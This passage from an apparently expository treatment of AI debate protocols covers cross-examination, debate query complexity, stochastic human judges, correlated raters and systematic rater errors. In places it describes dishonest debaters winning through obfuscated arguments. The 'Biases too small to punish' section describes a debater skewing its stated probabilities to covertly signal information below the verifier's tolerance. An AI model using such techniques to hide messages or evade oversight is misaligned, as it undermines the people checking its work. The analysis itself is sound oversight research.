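(O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1))

where O( ) here means "at most this much, up to a constant factor" and has nothing to do with the oracle. A runs M once. B has to rerun half-intervals to find out which one is wrong, but the intervals shrink by half each round, so this adds up to less than 2T steps. Keeping track of the position of M's head costs a further factor of log T. The verifier looks at about log T configurations of size S. It puts at most one question to O, because it checks only one step.

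In the contract machine, a configuration contains little more than the number of the next clause and the fact that M hasn't rejected yet. Suppose the contract is padded to 1,024 clauses as before, and only clause 613 is unsound. A claims that M finds nothing wrong in the first 512 clauses or in the remaining 512, and B disputes the claim about the second half. A's next midpoints are 768, 640, 576, 608, 624, 616, 612, 614 and 613, and after ten rounds only M's treatment of clause 613 remains in dispute. M also takes many small steps to copy each clause into a question. If that brings T to ten million, the debate has 24 rounds instead of ten.

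A program can do nearly all of the verifier's work, since checking the form of a configuration takes no judgment. The person answers only the last question. But when M keeps long notes, as in a large literature review, every configuration contains all of them, and the verifier has to read two dozen copies. Even so, the verifier's time grows only with S. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it grows with S² in the best known single-prover protocol of this type, which also relies on methods that fail once there is a black-box oracle.

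### Second protocol: check one line

With cross-examination, the verifier doesn't need to see any complete configuration, and the debate becomes much shorter:

1. A writes out the whole transcript of M's computation, with one line for each step, including every answer from O.
2. B names one line that it considers wrong, and the earlier lines that M reads in order to produce it.
3. The verifier reads only those lines and checks whether the disputed line follows from them. If the disputed line is an answer from O, the verifier puts the question to the judge. A wins if the line is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

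A true transcript passes this test whichever line B points to. A transcript with a false verdict must contain at least one line that doesn't follow from the lines it depends on, because if every line followed, the last one would be the true output of M. B can find such a line by running M and comparing the two transcripts.

B has to dispute the line that introduces the error, because the error can spread to later lines that follow correctly from the ones above them. If A falsely writes that clause 613 is sound, the final line "accept" still follows from the lines above it, so B would lose by disputing the verdict.

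The costs are

(O(T log T), O(l log T), O(1))

where l is again the length of a question. Each debater runs M once, with the same log T for bookkeeping. The verifier reads at most about l lines, since checking an answer from O means reading the question, and it takes log T bits to say where each line is. The size of M's notes no longer matters, and the length of the computation hardly does. If T rises from ten million to ten billion, the verifier's time goes up by about 43%, and the judge still answers at most one question.

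### The contract in the second protocol

A's transcript lists each clause, the question about it and the answer "sound", and ends with "accept". Suppose the judge would find clause 613 unsound. A has several ways to cheat:

- It can write "sound" for clause 613. B points to that answer, the judge reads clause 613 and says no, and B wins.
- It can write "unsound" and accept the contract anyway. B points to the line where M should have rejected. The verifier can check this against M's instructions without the judge.
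- It can ask about a milder clause in place of the real one. B points to the place where the question departs from the text of the contract, and again the judge isn't needed.

If all the clauses are sound, B still has to name one. It can choose whichever looks most doubtful, but the judge says yes and A wins. B is allowed only one objection, so it can't wear the judge down by raising many.

At three minutes per question, the judge spends three minutes on the contract instead of 50 hours. A debate about a contract of a million clauses would also take three minutes.

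A single prover could send identical messages for two judges who disagree only about clause 613. With two debaters, the messages can't all be the same, because an honest B points to the clause if the judge would reject it. If the judge would accept it, the honest A wins wherever B points. The verifier doesn't need to know which debater is honest, since the judge's single answer decides between them.

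The result also holds for computations much more complex than a list of clauses. Questions may depend on earlier answers, as in the contract with exceptions in Schedule C, because the transcript shows which question came next and B can dispute that too. The computation doesn't have to be robust either, because the judge has to rule on only one answer, even if that answer determines the whole outcome.

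A and B still have to predict all 1,000 answers, so debate doesn't reduce the total number of judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see a close connection between debate and process-based feedback, in which people supervise an AI's reasoning as well as its result. In debate, the raters supervise the reasoning one step at a time, and an opponent picks the step.

### When the AI proposes its own plan

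So far, M has been given in advance, as a set of instructions for reviewing a finished contract. More often, a client describes what she needs and leaves the AI to find a solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case by adding a first step, in which debater A produces a witness w, its proposed solution, along with any argument needed to support it. M is now a procedure for checking solutions, and the debaters run the second protocol on x and w together. This works for every problem in NP^O.

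In the caffeine example, the researcher no longer writes the plan for reviewing the evidence. She asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students and tells the AI to devise a plan, justify each step, and carry it out. The plan and its justification are w. M's instructions are to check that every step is clearly correct and then execute the plan. Following them by hand would take a great many human judgments. In the debate, B has to find one step that a person would not accept, and the judge looks at that step.

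The number of questions is still constant, and the verifier's time is still O(l log T). The theorem gives the debaters' time as O(T), although the protocol it uses takes O(T log T). These costs include only the work done once w exists. The theorem doesn't guarantee that A can find a good contract, because honest debaters receive w as part of their input.

If B shows that A's draft has an unsound clause, the client learns only that this draft is no good, since A may have missed a better one. Where safety is the concern, this is the better way to err, because a weak A leads to rejected plans rather than bad plans that pass.

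### What the honest debater must be able to do

The theorems require an honest debater that can carry out the whole computation. For the contract, this means reading every clause, which takes a language model little compute. For a plan that people would need 50,000 hours to review in full, the debater has to do the equivalent of all that work, including making every judgment.

A debater also has to predict those judgments correctly. Suppose again that B is right about 99.9% of clauses, that its mistakes are independent, and that exactly one of the 1,000 clauses is unsound. B will almost certainly notice the unsound clause, but will also wrongly suspect one other on average. If B can't tell which suspicions are correct and picks one at random, it names the unsound clause only about 63% of the time. Letting B name three clauses raises this to about 98%. The judge then answers three questions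 instead of one, which is still a constant number.

If the contract is acceptable, A can ignore its own doubts and write "sound" on every line. A literature review is harder for A because the right answers are a mixture of yes and no, so an opponent that notices one wrong prediction can win against a correct conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume AI systems are more accurate than they are, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters. They give a separate protocol for judges whose answers vary at random.

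The last requirement is a transcript that people could check in full, given enough time. Nobody has to check all of it, but each line must be a step that a person or a simple rule can assess. A clause-by-clause review of a contract could plausibly meet this requirement. It is less likely to be met by an AI that has learned from millions of contracts to predict which ones will end in court, since the AI may reach a correct verdict quickly but have no series of steps that would convince a lawyer. Without those steps, A can't write the transcript that the debate needs to start.

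Unbounded debaters don't have this problem, since they can argue about transcripts too long for anyone to write down. Li and colleagues therefore describe doubly-efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether there is a model in between, where the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation but there need not be a transcript that people could check. They see obfuscated arguments as the main obstacle, because a dishonest debater can produce one quickly but an honest debater might need exponential time to refute it.

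## How much of a debate must the judge read?

In the debate about the contract, a person rules on one clause, but the verifier first has to read which clause B objects to. If the contract has 1,024 clauses, the clause number takes ten bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes these bits in its measure. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, or DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a verifier has to inspect to decide f correctly, counting bits of the input and the transcript equally.

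### Bits read and questions asked

In this model, the input x is a string of n bits, and f(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A argues that f(x) is 1, and B argues that it is 0. Both debaters see x, have unlimited computing power, and take turns writing bits for a fixed number of rounds. The verifier is a decision tree that reads at most ℓ bits of the input and the transcript. A protocol is valid if, for every x, the debater arguing for the correct answer can win whatever the other writes. DQC(f) is the smallest ℓ for which a valid protocol exists.

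This definition has no oracle, because f is a fixed function that everyone knows. To include the judge, let the bit xᵢ be the answer to "Is clause i sound?", so that reading xᵢ means asking a person. For the contract, f is then the AND of 1,024 bits. B writes the ten-bit number of a clause, and the verifier reads it, asks the judge about that clause, and adopts the answer as its verdict. The verifier has read 11 bits, only one of which was a judgment. For a contract of a million clauses, it would read 21 bits, still with only one judgment.

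The 2023 theorem that debate needs only a constant number of queries to the judge is compatible with a logarithmic number of bits read, because the logarithm is the length of an address, which a program can read without involving a person.

### Walking down a circuit

A Boolean circuit computes f with gates that each combine two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Suppose the circuit for f has only AND and OR gates, with any negations moved to the inputs. The debaters can settle f(x) as follows:

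1. They start at the output gate. A says its value is 1, and B says it is 0.
2. If it is an AND gate, B points to an input of the gate that B says is 0. If it is an OR gate, A points to an input that A says is 1.
3. They move to the gate that supplies this input and repeat step 2.
4. When they reach a bit of x, the verifier reads it, flipping it if there is a negation. A wins if the result is 1, and B wins if it is 0.

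A debater who is right about one gate stays right all the way down. If B is right that an AND gate is 0, at least one of its inputs is 0 and B can point to it. If A is right that the gate is 1, both inputs are 1 and A is right about whichever one B picks. OR gates work the same way with the roles reversed. Each step adds one bit for the verifier to read, so

DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1

Karchmer and Wigderson invented a game of this kind to study how much two parties have to communicate.

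The contract needs only AND gates, in ten layers, so B makes every move, and the ten moves give the clause number. Suppose each clause comes in two drafts and only one has to be sound. This adds a layer of OR gates at the bottom. B picks the clause with ten bits, A picks the better draft with one bit, and the judge's ruling on that draft adds one more, for a total of 12 bits.

### Pointing to one faulty gate

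Some circuits are small but deep. Take one with 1,000 input bits and a million gates in 1,000 layers. The walk would take 1,001 bits, which is one more than the verifier would need to read the whole input. Cross-examination, in which B disputes a single line of A's work, does far better here:

1. A writes down the value of every gate.
2. B writes the number of one gate.
3. The verifier reads that number, A's value for the gate, and the values of the gate's two inputs. B wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if the gate is the output gate and A has given it the value 0. Otherwise A wins.

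A list that ends in a false 1 must contain a faulty gate, just as a transcript with a false verdict must contain a faulty line. The verifier reads one address and three values, so

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3

With a million gates, the address takes 20 bits and the total is 23. A billion gates would raise the total to 33. The gates can be any two-input type, since the verifier only has to look up what each type does.

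For the plain contract, with 1,023 AND gates, this method takes 13 bits and the walk takes 11, so the walk is still better for shallow circuits.

### Why about log n bits are necessary

A verifier that reads at most ℓ bits has one place to look first, at most two places to look second, at most four third, and so on. Over all its possible runs, it can look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. Suppose f depends on all n input bits, but the verifier never looks at x₇. Then flipping x₇ can't affect which debater is able to force a win, although for some inputs it changes f(x). The protocol must therefore be wrong on one of those inputs. A valid protocol needs 2^ℓ − 1 to be at least n, which gives

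DQC(f) > log₂ n

The contract has 1,024 clauses, but a verifier that reads ten bits can reach at most 1,023 places. It therefore needs 11 bits, so the debate described above is optimal.

For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for such an input "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". That conclusion is too strong, because 20 is only a lower bound. If the smallest known circuit for the problem has n³ gates, the judge in the protocol above reads 63 bits.

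That is still very few, but most functions need far larger circuits, with roughly 2^n/n² gates according to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026). Debate saves reading on problems that have some structure for the debaters to argue about, but it hardly helps with these functions. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, and fewer than 2^560,000 different verifiers that read at most 15 bits, even allowing for every useful length of transcript. So for nearly all functions of 20 bits, the verifier has to read at least 16 bits.

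### Which problems need only O(log n) bits

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues identifies these problems exactly:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The suffix "/poly" means that a machine with a polynomial amount of tape also gets an advice string of polynomial length, which can depend only on the length of the input. The advice need not be computable. For example, let f(x) be yes if the nth Turing machine prints digits forever, where n is the length of x, and no otherwise. No Turing machine can decide f for all n, but one bit of advice for each length is enough to give the answer. The theorem has to include such cases because DQC allows a different verifier for each n, so the designer can build the right bit into each verifier, which then outputs it without reading anything.

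Every problem in PSPACE/poly can be decided by a debate in which the verifier reads only O(log n) bits. The proof starts from the result of Irving and colleagues that debates of polynomial length, with a polynomial-time verifier, can decide everything in PSPACE. That verifier may read the entire transcript. In the new protocol, debaters A and B hold the same debate, but the ruling is postponed. A then writes out the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the original verifier's ruling, with any advice built in, and B points to a faulty gate. If the circuit has n^c gates, the new verifier reads c log₂ n + 3 bits. Repeating the construction on the new verifier doesn't reduce the number further, because a verifier that reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and checking that circuit in the same way would take ℓ + 3 bits.

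For the converse, suppose a verifier reads at most a·log₂ n bits. It can then look in fewer than n^a places, and the debaters can skip any round in which it never looks. A debater's later moves may depend on what its opponent wrote in a skipped round, but the honest debater can imagine a reply and continue as if it had received it, because its strategy beats every reply. The remaining debate has polynomial length. The advice is a table, also of polynomial length, that lists where the verifier looks next after each pattern of answers and which verdict it finally gives. With this table, a machine can search through all possible debates one at a time in polynomial space.

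Together, the two directions mean that if a verifier can decide a problem by reading all of a polynomial-length debate, it can also decide that problem by reading O(log n) well-chosen bits of a suitably extended debate.

### The link to circuit lower bounds

A function with a small circuit has a small DQC, so a proof that a function's DQC is large also proves that it has no small circuit. DQC(f) is at most log₂(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates in a circuit for f. If DQC(f) is at least log₂ n + 6, then log₂(size) is at least log₂ n + 3, and the circuit needs at least 8n gates.

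This would have been a record for a function in NP when the paper appeared in February 2026. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the best lower bounds of the time as about 5n gates for circuits without XOR gates and 3.1n for circuits that may use any two-input gate. Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, report that the second bound stayed at 3n for more than thirty years. They also report a newer bound of about 4n, by Mishra and Santhanam.

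*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Daniel Weis raised the record much further in November 2026. He used a theorem from OpenAI to show that a problem in P, essentially telling whether a list contains a repeated word, needs on the order of n(log n)^η gates for some constant η > 0. For large n this bound exceeds 8n, so a proof that DQC is at least log₂ n + 6 would no longer break the record. Breaking it would now take a lower bound on DQC of log₂ n plus a term that grows faster than η log₂ log₂ n.

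The implication holds in only one direction. Theorists expect some problems in PSPACE to need circuits of exponential size, but every problem in PSPACE has a DQC of O(log n). Weis's result therefore doesn't mean that the judge must read more of a debate.

### Tossing coins

Randomness barely reduces how much the verifier must read. If f depends on all n bits, a randomized verifier that errs with probability at most 1/3 must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

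In the contract example, suppose A writes that every clause is sound and B points to clause 613. The transcript is the same whether the clause is unsound and B is honest, or the clause is sound and B is bluffing. Only the judgment on clause 613 distinguishes the two cases. A decision tree that reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can reach less than an eighth of the clauses. If B's target is equally likely to be any clause, the tree misses it with probability at least 7/8 and must then guess, so its error is at least 7/16. Choosing at random among several such trees doesn't reduce the error.

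Brown-Cohen and colleagues also bound how many more bits a verifier must read if it cannot use randomness. If a randomized verifier reads q bits of an input and transcript whose combined length is L bits, a deterministic one needs to read at most q + log₂ L + 10. When L is a million, that is at most about 30 extra bits. The proof replaces the coin tosses with a majority vote among a fixed list of decision trees. A writes out the vote as a circuit, and B cross-examines it.

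Coins are more useful to a verifier that has little memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) proves that a verifier with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can check debates for every problem in P, with the chance of error as small as desired. The debaters simulate a machine with several reading heads. The verifier secretly picks one head and checks every report about it. This verifier reads the debate in order and stores almost nothing, whereas a low DQC requires a verifier that can jump straight to the right place.

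### What the count leaves out

The verifier can read just 23 bits for a million gates only because A writes a million bits, most of which the verifier ignores. DQC does not count the bits A writes. By comparison, Guan and colleagues give separate bounds for their single-prover protocol on oracle queries, communication, the prover's running time and the verifier's running time.

DQC also doesn't count the debaters' computation. This matters little in the protocol for a known circuit, where an honest debater only has to evaluate the gates. But the main theorem covers all of PSPACE, where choosing the right move may take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading O(log n) bits is still enough when both debaters have limited computing power.

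Bits also differ in how much work they require of the judge. Reading one digit of a clause number takes no effort, while deciding the bit for whether clause 613 is sound takes three minutes. The paper lists the use of human judgments as oracle queries as another open problem, but its protocol extends easily to the case where some gates are questions to the judge, each with l input bits. If B points to such a gate, the verifier reads the address, the question and A's answer, which total log₂(size) + l + 1 bits, and then asks the judge for one judgment. With a million gates and questions of 10,000 bits, the verifier reads 10,021 bits, nearly all of them the text of one clause, so in practice the length of the question matters much more than the logarithm.

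The main theorem can't shorten every debate that a person would otherwise read in full. In its first direction, A writes out the verifier's ruling gate by gate, which requires everyone to know the verifier's circuit. A person who listens to both sides and decides who was more convincing has no such circuit, so the debaters have to break the dispute down themselves until they reach a question short enough to ask that person.

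## What if people answer the same question differently each time?

In the debates so far, everyone who asked about clause 613 got the same answer. But real raters disagree about hard cases, and one rater may change her mind from day to day. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also study a stochastic oracle. It has a fixed probability of answering yes to each question z, and it makes a new, independent draw whenever someone asks z. They describe a draw as picking a random person and asking for their judgment. If 75% of people find a clause sound, the oracle answers yes to it with probability 0.75.

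M's output is now random too. M decides a problem if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when the right answer is no.

The contract machine does badly by this standard because it needs 1,000 yes answers in a row. If 99.99% of people find each clause sound, it accepts with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If 99.9% do, the probability is 37%, which is too high to count as a no and too low to count as a yes. The probability exceeds 2/3 only if nearly 99.96% of people find each clause sound.

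### How small errors add up

A difference of 0.09 percentage points per clause was enough to lower the contract's probability from 90% to 37%. In general, an error of about 1/T in the probability at each step can add up over T steps to a constant error in the verdict, however large T is.

Inconsistent answers are a problem for debate because the verifier checks only one step. If the whole computation asks T questions, a dishonest debater could shift every probability by 1/T, and no single step would look wrong. Measuring a probability to within 1/T can take on the order of T² samples, far more than the T questions in the computation.

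Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the theorem to machines that tolerate small errors. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

This condition means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that M outputs yes changes by at most Kδ. Any machine that makes at most T queries satisfies it with K = T, so the condition is informative only when K is much smaller than T.

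A machine that picks one clause at random and repeats the judge's answer has K = 1, since its chance of saying yes is the average over the clauses. A machine that reports whether the number of yes answers is odd is at the other extreme, with a K of about 1,000 when there are 1,000 answers. The contract machine's K is also about 1,000. Suppose all 1,000 answers are certain under O, and each is wrong with probability 0.1% under O′. The first machine's chance of saying yes changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the odd-or-even machine is now wrong 43% of the time.

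Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that if tiny errors can overturn a result, computing it accurately is hardly meaningful, even with real human data. This is a fair criticism of the contract procedure, which lets one eccentric rater cause a good draft to be rejected. A better procedure would ask 101 people about each clause and use the majority answer. If at least 90% of people agree about every clause, K falls from about 1,000 to just under 4, because the probabilities have to shift by more than a quarter before any majority is at risk of changing.

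The same redundancy didn't help with a single prover, but here the Lipschitz condition limits how much each question's probability can change, so changes can't accumulate on one clause. For the same reason, K can be small when one answer is decisive. For example, a review whose conclusion depends on a single question has K = 1.

A majority vote among 1,000 answers has a K of about 25, because the definition covers every input, including those where opinion is almost evenly split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean 4, which lets a computer check each step. That version holds the input fixed in the Lipschitz condition, according to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software. If 90% of people answer yes to every question about that input, K for the majority vote is then below 3.

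### The debate, step by step

In the deterministic protocol, A writes out M's transcript and B points to a false line. With random answers, "the judge said yes" may be neither true nor false, because a different draw could have gone the other way. A therefore has to state a probability before each draw. Let d be 150K, rounded up. A claims that M says yes with probability at least 2/3, B disputes this, and they go through M's transcript one bit at a time:

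1. A states the probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that M reads at this step.
2. A asks a separate copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A for another. They add the two and drop the whole-number part.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. B may stop the debate if it thinks that p̂ is wrong. If it doesn't, they go on to the next bit.
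5. If B stops the debate at a question to O, the verifier puts that question to O r = 192 d² log 100 times. B wins if the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and A wins otherwise.
6. If B never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

Most steps only copy symbols or apply a rule, so the right probability is 0 or 1 and the verifier can check it without asking anyone.

Both debaters contribute to the random number because otherwise A could state honest probabilities and then choose outcomes that favor it. The two numbers are added and the whole-number part is dropped, so if one copy says 0.9 and the other 0.4, the result is 0.3. The result is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is uniformly random and the other copy hasn't seen it. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, presents a slightly simpler protocol in Lean, where an outside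 coin replaces the two numbers and B has to accept or reject p̂ before the toss.

An honest B estimates each probability to within 1/(8d) and stops the debate if p̂ differs from its estimate by at least 1/(2d). In that case, p̂ differs from the true probability by at least 3/(8d). The verifier's estimate is also within 1/(8d) of the true probability, except with probability below 1/50, so the verifier finds that p̂ differs from its estimate by at least 1/(4d), and B wins.

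The proof needs the Lipschitz condition because smaller lies can go unpunished. If every stated probability is within 1/d of the truth, the debate is equivalent to a run of M with a slightly different oracle. By the Lipschitz condition, M's chance of outputting yes then changes by at most K/d, or 1/150. After allowing for sampling errors, the proof shows that the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the other debater does.

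This is Theorem 6.2 of the paper. Its costs, for the debaters' time, the verifier's time and the questions to the judge, are

(O(K² T log T), O(K² + l log T), O(K²))

The same bounds hold if A first proposes a solution and M is a randomized procedure for checking it. Running M directly takes at most T questions, so debate saves judgments only if K² is well below T. It saves the most when K stays constant as T grows.

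### A disputed study of caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the protocol to their caffeine review. Suppose A excludes a study for flawed methods and claims that a person would see a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If B stops the debate here, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw, and A wins if the share who see one is close enough to 3/4.

With K = 1, "close enough" means within 1/600. If A estimates 75%, A wins if the share is between about 74.8% and 75.2% but loses if it is 76%, although few people would call 75% a bad estimate of 76%. To be safe from sampling error, an honest A must be accurate to within 1/1,200, or a twelfth of a percentage point, on every question in the review.

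In the theorem, the debaters reach this accuracy by sampling O even more often than the verifier does. In practice, a language model would state its prediction directly, and that prediction would have to be extremely well calibrated.

### How large is the constant?

For K = 1, d is 150 and r is

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

The logarithm is natural because the proof bounds the sampling error with a power of e. So one dispute takes about 20 million human judgments. At three minutes each, that is roughly a million hours, or a year of full-time work for 500 people.

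The number grows with K²:

| Procedure | K | Questions in one run | Judgments to settle one dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about one random clause | 1 | 1 | 20 million |
| Ask 101 people about each of 1,000 clauses; every clause needs a majority | about 4 | 101,000 | 320 million |
| Majority vote among 1,000 answers | about 25 | 1,000 | 12 billion |
| Ask one person about each of 1,000 clauses; every answer must be yes | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 trillion |

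In every row, running the procedure takes far fewer judgments than settling a dispute about it. With these constants, debate saves judgments only if K is less than √T/4,460, where T now counts only the questions to the judge. A computation that asks a billion questions meets this condition if K is at most 7.

"A constant number of judgments" therefore means that the count does not grow with the number of questions M asks. With K = 1, a dispute takes 20 million judgments whether M asks a thousand questions or a trillion. When the judge always gives the same answer, a dispute takes one judgment. The paper uses the same phrase for both results, so they are easy to confuse.

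The judge is needed only if B stops the debate, and a B that stops a debate against an honest A will almost certainly lose, so two well-trained debaters should have few disputes. But training them requires disputes that someone settles correctly. A single debate is also unreliable, since the honest debater may win only 60% of the time. At that rate, getting the error below 1% requires a majority verdict over about 130 debates, each of which could end in a dispute.

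The printed constants are larger than they need to be. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound on sampling error, reduces the 20 million judgments to 3.3 million. The same proof also works with d = 20K in place of 150K. Together, the two changes reduce a dispute to about 59,000 judgments, or 2,900 hours, though the smaller d lowers the honest debater's guaranteed chance of winning from 60% to about 56%. The Lean version uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust those. Whatever the constants, detecting a difference of δ between two proportions near one half takes on the order of 1/δ² answers.

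### Biases too small to punish

The verifier's tolerance also lets a debater make some choices that don't affect the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers a debater that wins honestly but shifts every probability it states in the same direction to convey something else. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, it might choose evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

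A lean smaller than 1/(16d), which is 0.04 percentage points per step for K = 1, hardly affects who wins. The information that the transcript reveals grows at least in proportion to the square of the lean times the number of steps, until nothing is left to reveal. Ignoring constants, a lean of this size could be detected from the transcript after about six million steps. The theorem assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%, but most steps in a typical computation are mechanical and cannot have a lean.

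The paper's remedy is to let B also challenge A's average error over the last W steps. A debater that is always biased in one direction by at least 1/(d√W) then wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest one still wins at least 60% of the time. Catching a bias of 1/(16d) requires W = 256, so the verifier has to measure the average 16 times as precisely as before, which takes about 256 times as many judgments. A debater that was biased upward at some steps and downward at others, in a prearranged pattern, would still have an average error near zero.

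### Asking one person twice, or many people once

The 20 million answers to a disputed question have to be independent draws. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) examines what happens when they aren't. Wang's oracle is an AI model that a program calls, but the mathematics applies to any source of random answers. A fresh-response oracle makes a new draw at every call, like the oracle of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A cached-response oracle makes one draw the first time it receives a question and gives the same answer whenever that question is repeated.

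Suppose a clause is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each draw gives the right answer with probability 75%. With cached responses, a checker that can ask only this question will be right at most 75% of the time, however often it asks. In general, the limit is (1 + v)/2, where v is the total variation distance between the answer distributions for sound and unsound clauses. The distance is 0 if both clauses get the same mix of answers, 1 if their answers never overlap, and 0.5 in this example.

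With fresh responses, the majority's error rate falls exponentially as the number of answers grows. The majority of 19 answers is wrong less than 1% of the time, and in the long run each further answer multiplies the error rate by about 0.87. Taking the majority helps only because each answer is right more than half the time.

Asking one person twice is close to the cached case, especially if she remembers her first answer, while asking many randomly chosen people is close to the fresh case. Wang points out that different questions can still add evidence when responses are cached, so rewording the question might help. But a rater who recognizes the question will probably repeat her first answer.

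In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cached answers waste the judge's time and can also make a correct debater lose. Suppose the verifier asks the same rater about the caffeine study 20 million times, and she always gives the same answer. The share of answers that report a flaw is then either 0% or 100%, so A loses even though A's figure of 3/4 is exactly right for the population. B could therefore win any debate by stopping it at a question on which people disagree.

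The verifier therefore needs many raters, but perhaps not 20 million. Suppose the developer has a pool of 1,000 raters, each of whom always gives the same answer to the same question, and defines O as the answer of a random member of the pool. The verifier can then learn the exact share who say yes by asking everyone once, which takes 1,000 judgments, or 50 hours. But A has to predict how many of these particular 1,000 people will say yes, and it loses if it is off by two.

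Using different people doesn't guarantee independence either. Raters who work for one company read the same instructions and may discuss hard cases over lunch. If any two answers have correlation c, then k answers are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones, which is never more than 1/c. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* applies this standard formula to a later debate protocol. With a correlation of just 0.01, 20 million answers are worth about 100 independent ones. If the true share is 75%, the sampled share will typically be off by about four percentage points, or 26 times the verifier's tolerance, and collecting more answers from the same raters won't bring it any closer.

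## What if human answers are systematically wrong?

Asking more people reduces random error but not the error they share, so it helps only if most of them are right. Suppose clause 613 contains an indemnity that a court would strike down, but 70% of lawyers would call the clause sound. One randomly chosen lawyer is right 30% of the time. A majority vote of 11 lawyers is right about 8% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right less than once in 10,000 times.

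The debate theorems don't protect against this, because they treat O's answers as correct. Suppose O stands for the majority view among lawyers and the other 999 clauses are sound. M^O then accepts a bad contract, and the theorem, which is still valid, guarantees that the debater defending the contract can win against an opponent who correctly objects to clause 613.

Training could also make such flaws more common than they are in contracts written by people. If developers reward an AI for drafts that survive debate, it loses reward for flaws that lawyers notice but not for those they reliably miss.

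### Assuming that errors are rare

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a way to make debate more robust to such errors. Irving writes H for the human oracle, whose answers may vary at random and may also be wrong. The usual theorems assume that M would give a safe answer if run in full with H, and that debate is necessary only because a full run is impractical. This is a demanding assumption when H represents real people, because M must sample enough answers to overcome random noise and ask different questions to get around systematic errors.

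Irving thinks it more realistic that a developer starts with a machine N that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, but is unsafe with H. The developer then adds an assumption about people, called claim G:

H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions x drawn from μ

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions. Nobody knows in advance which questions people get wrong. The aim is either a new debate protocol that is safe whenever G is true, or a way to turn N into a more robust machine M and run the old protocol on M. Irving wants an assumption that is sensible given what we know about people, can be checked by experiment, and leads to workable protocols.

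G resembles the condition for robust computations, whose output stays the same when a fraction ε of the answers is changed. In that condition ε is a fraction of the answers in one run, whereas in G it is a fraction of everything that μ covers, including questions that the debate never reaches.

### Letting Bob rewrite answers

In the new protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also gets a power that Alice doesn't have:

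1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which labels every possible question 0 or 1.
2. R may label at most an ε-fraction of questions 1, measured by μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a question to H and R labels it 1, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Letting Bob change any answers he chooses, up to his allowance, protects against wrong answers. If G is true, people's actual mistakes fit within that allowance, so Bob can correct exactly those answers. The debate then proceeds as if the judge never erred, and a false claim loses. However, when Alice is right, she has to win even if Bob spoils correct answers. According to Irving, in the equilibrium between debaters with unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

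Some questions have such arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 1,000 studies support it, and a person asked about each study would say that 700 do. If μ is uniform over these 1,000 questions and ε = 5%, Bob can change 50 answers from yes to no. That leaves 650, so Alice still wins. A contract that passes only if all of its 1,000 clauses are acceptable has no robust argument. If μ is uniform over the clauses, ε = 0.1% lets Bob change one answer, which is enough to make any such contract fail. With a smaller ε, Bob can't change any answers, but G then implies that people make no mistakes about this contract.

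Bob can restore the right answers only if he knows where people go wrong. An unbounded Bob knows this by assumption. If the debaters are limited, for example to small circuits, the equilibrium can account only for sets of errors that have an efficient description. "Every indemnity clause under Scottish law" is such a set, but a million unrelated slips may not be. Systematic errors tend to follow a pattern, so this restriction may do less harm than it first appears. Irving guesses, without confidence, that something meaningful still holds for limited debaters.

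### A frozen copy of Bob

The rule is also impractical, because R has an entry for every possible question and Bob can't write it all down. If he instead announced his rejections one at a time, he could reject every question that came up and claim that he would have rejected no others.

Irving's solution uses the same trick as cross-examination:

1. The debate starts with a question x.
2. The developer takes a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
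3. To find out whether R rejects a question y, the verifier asks Cliff, then resets Cliff to the snapshot.
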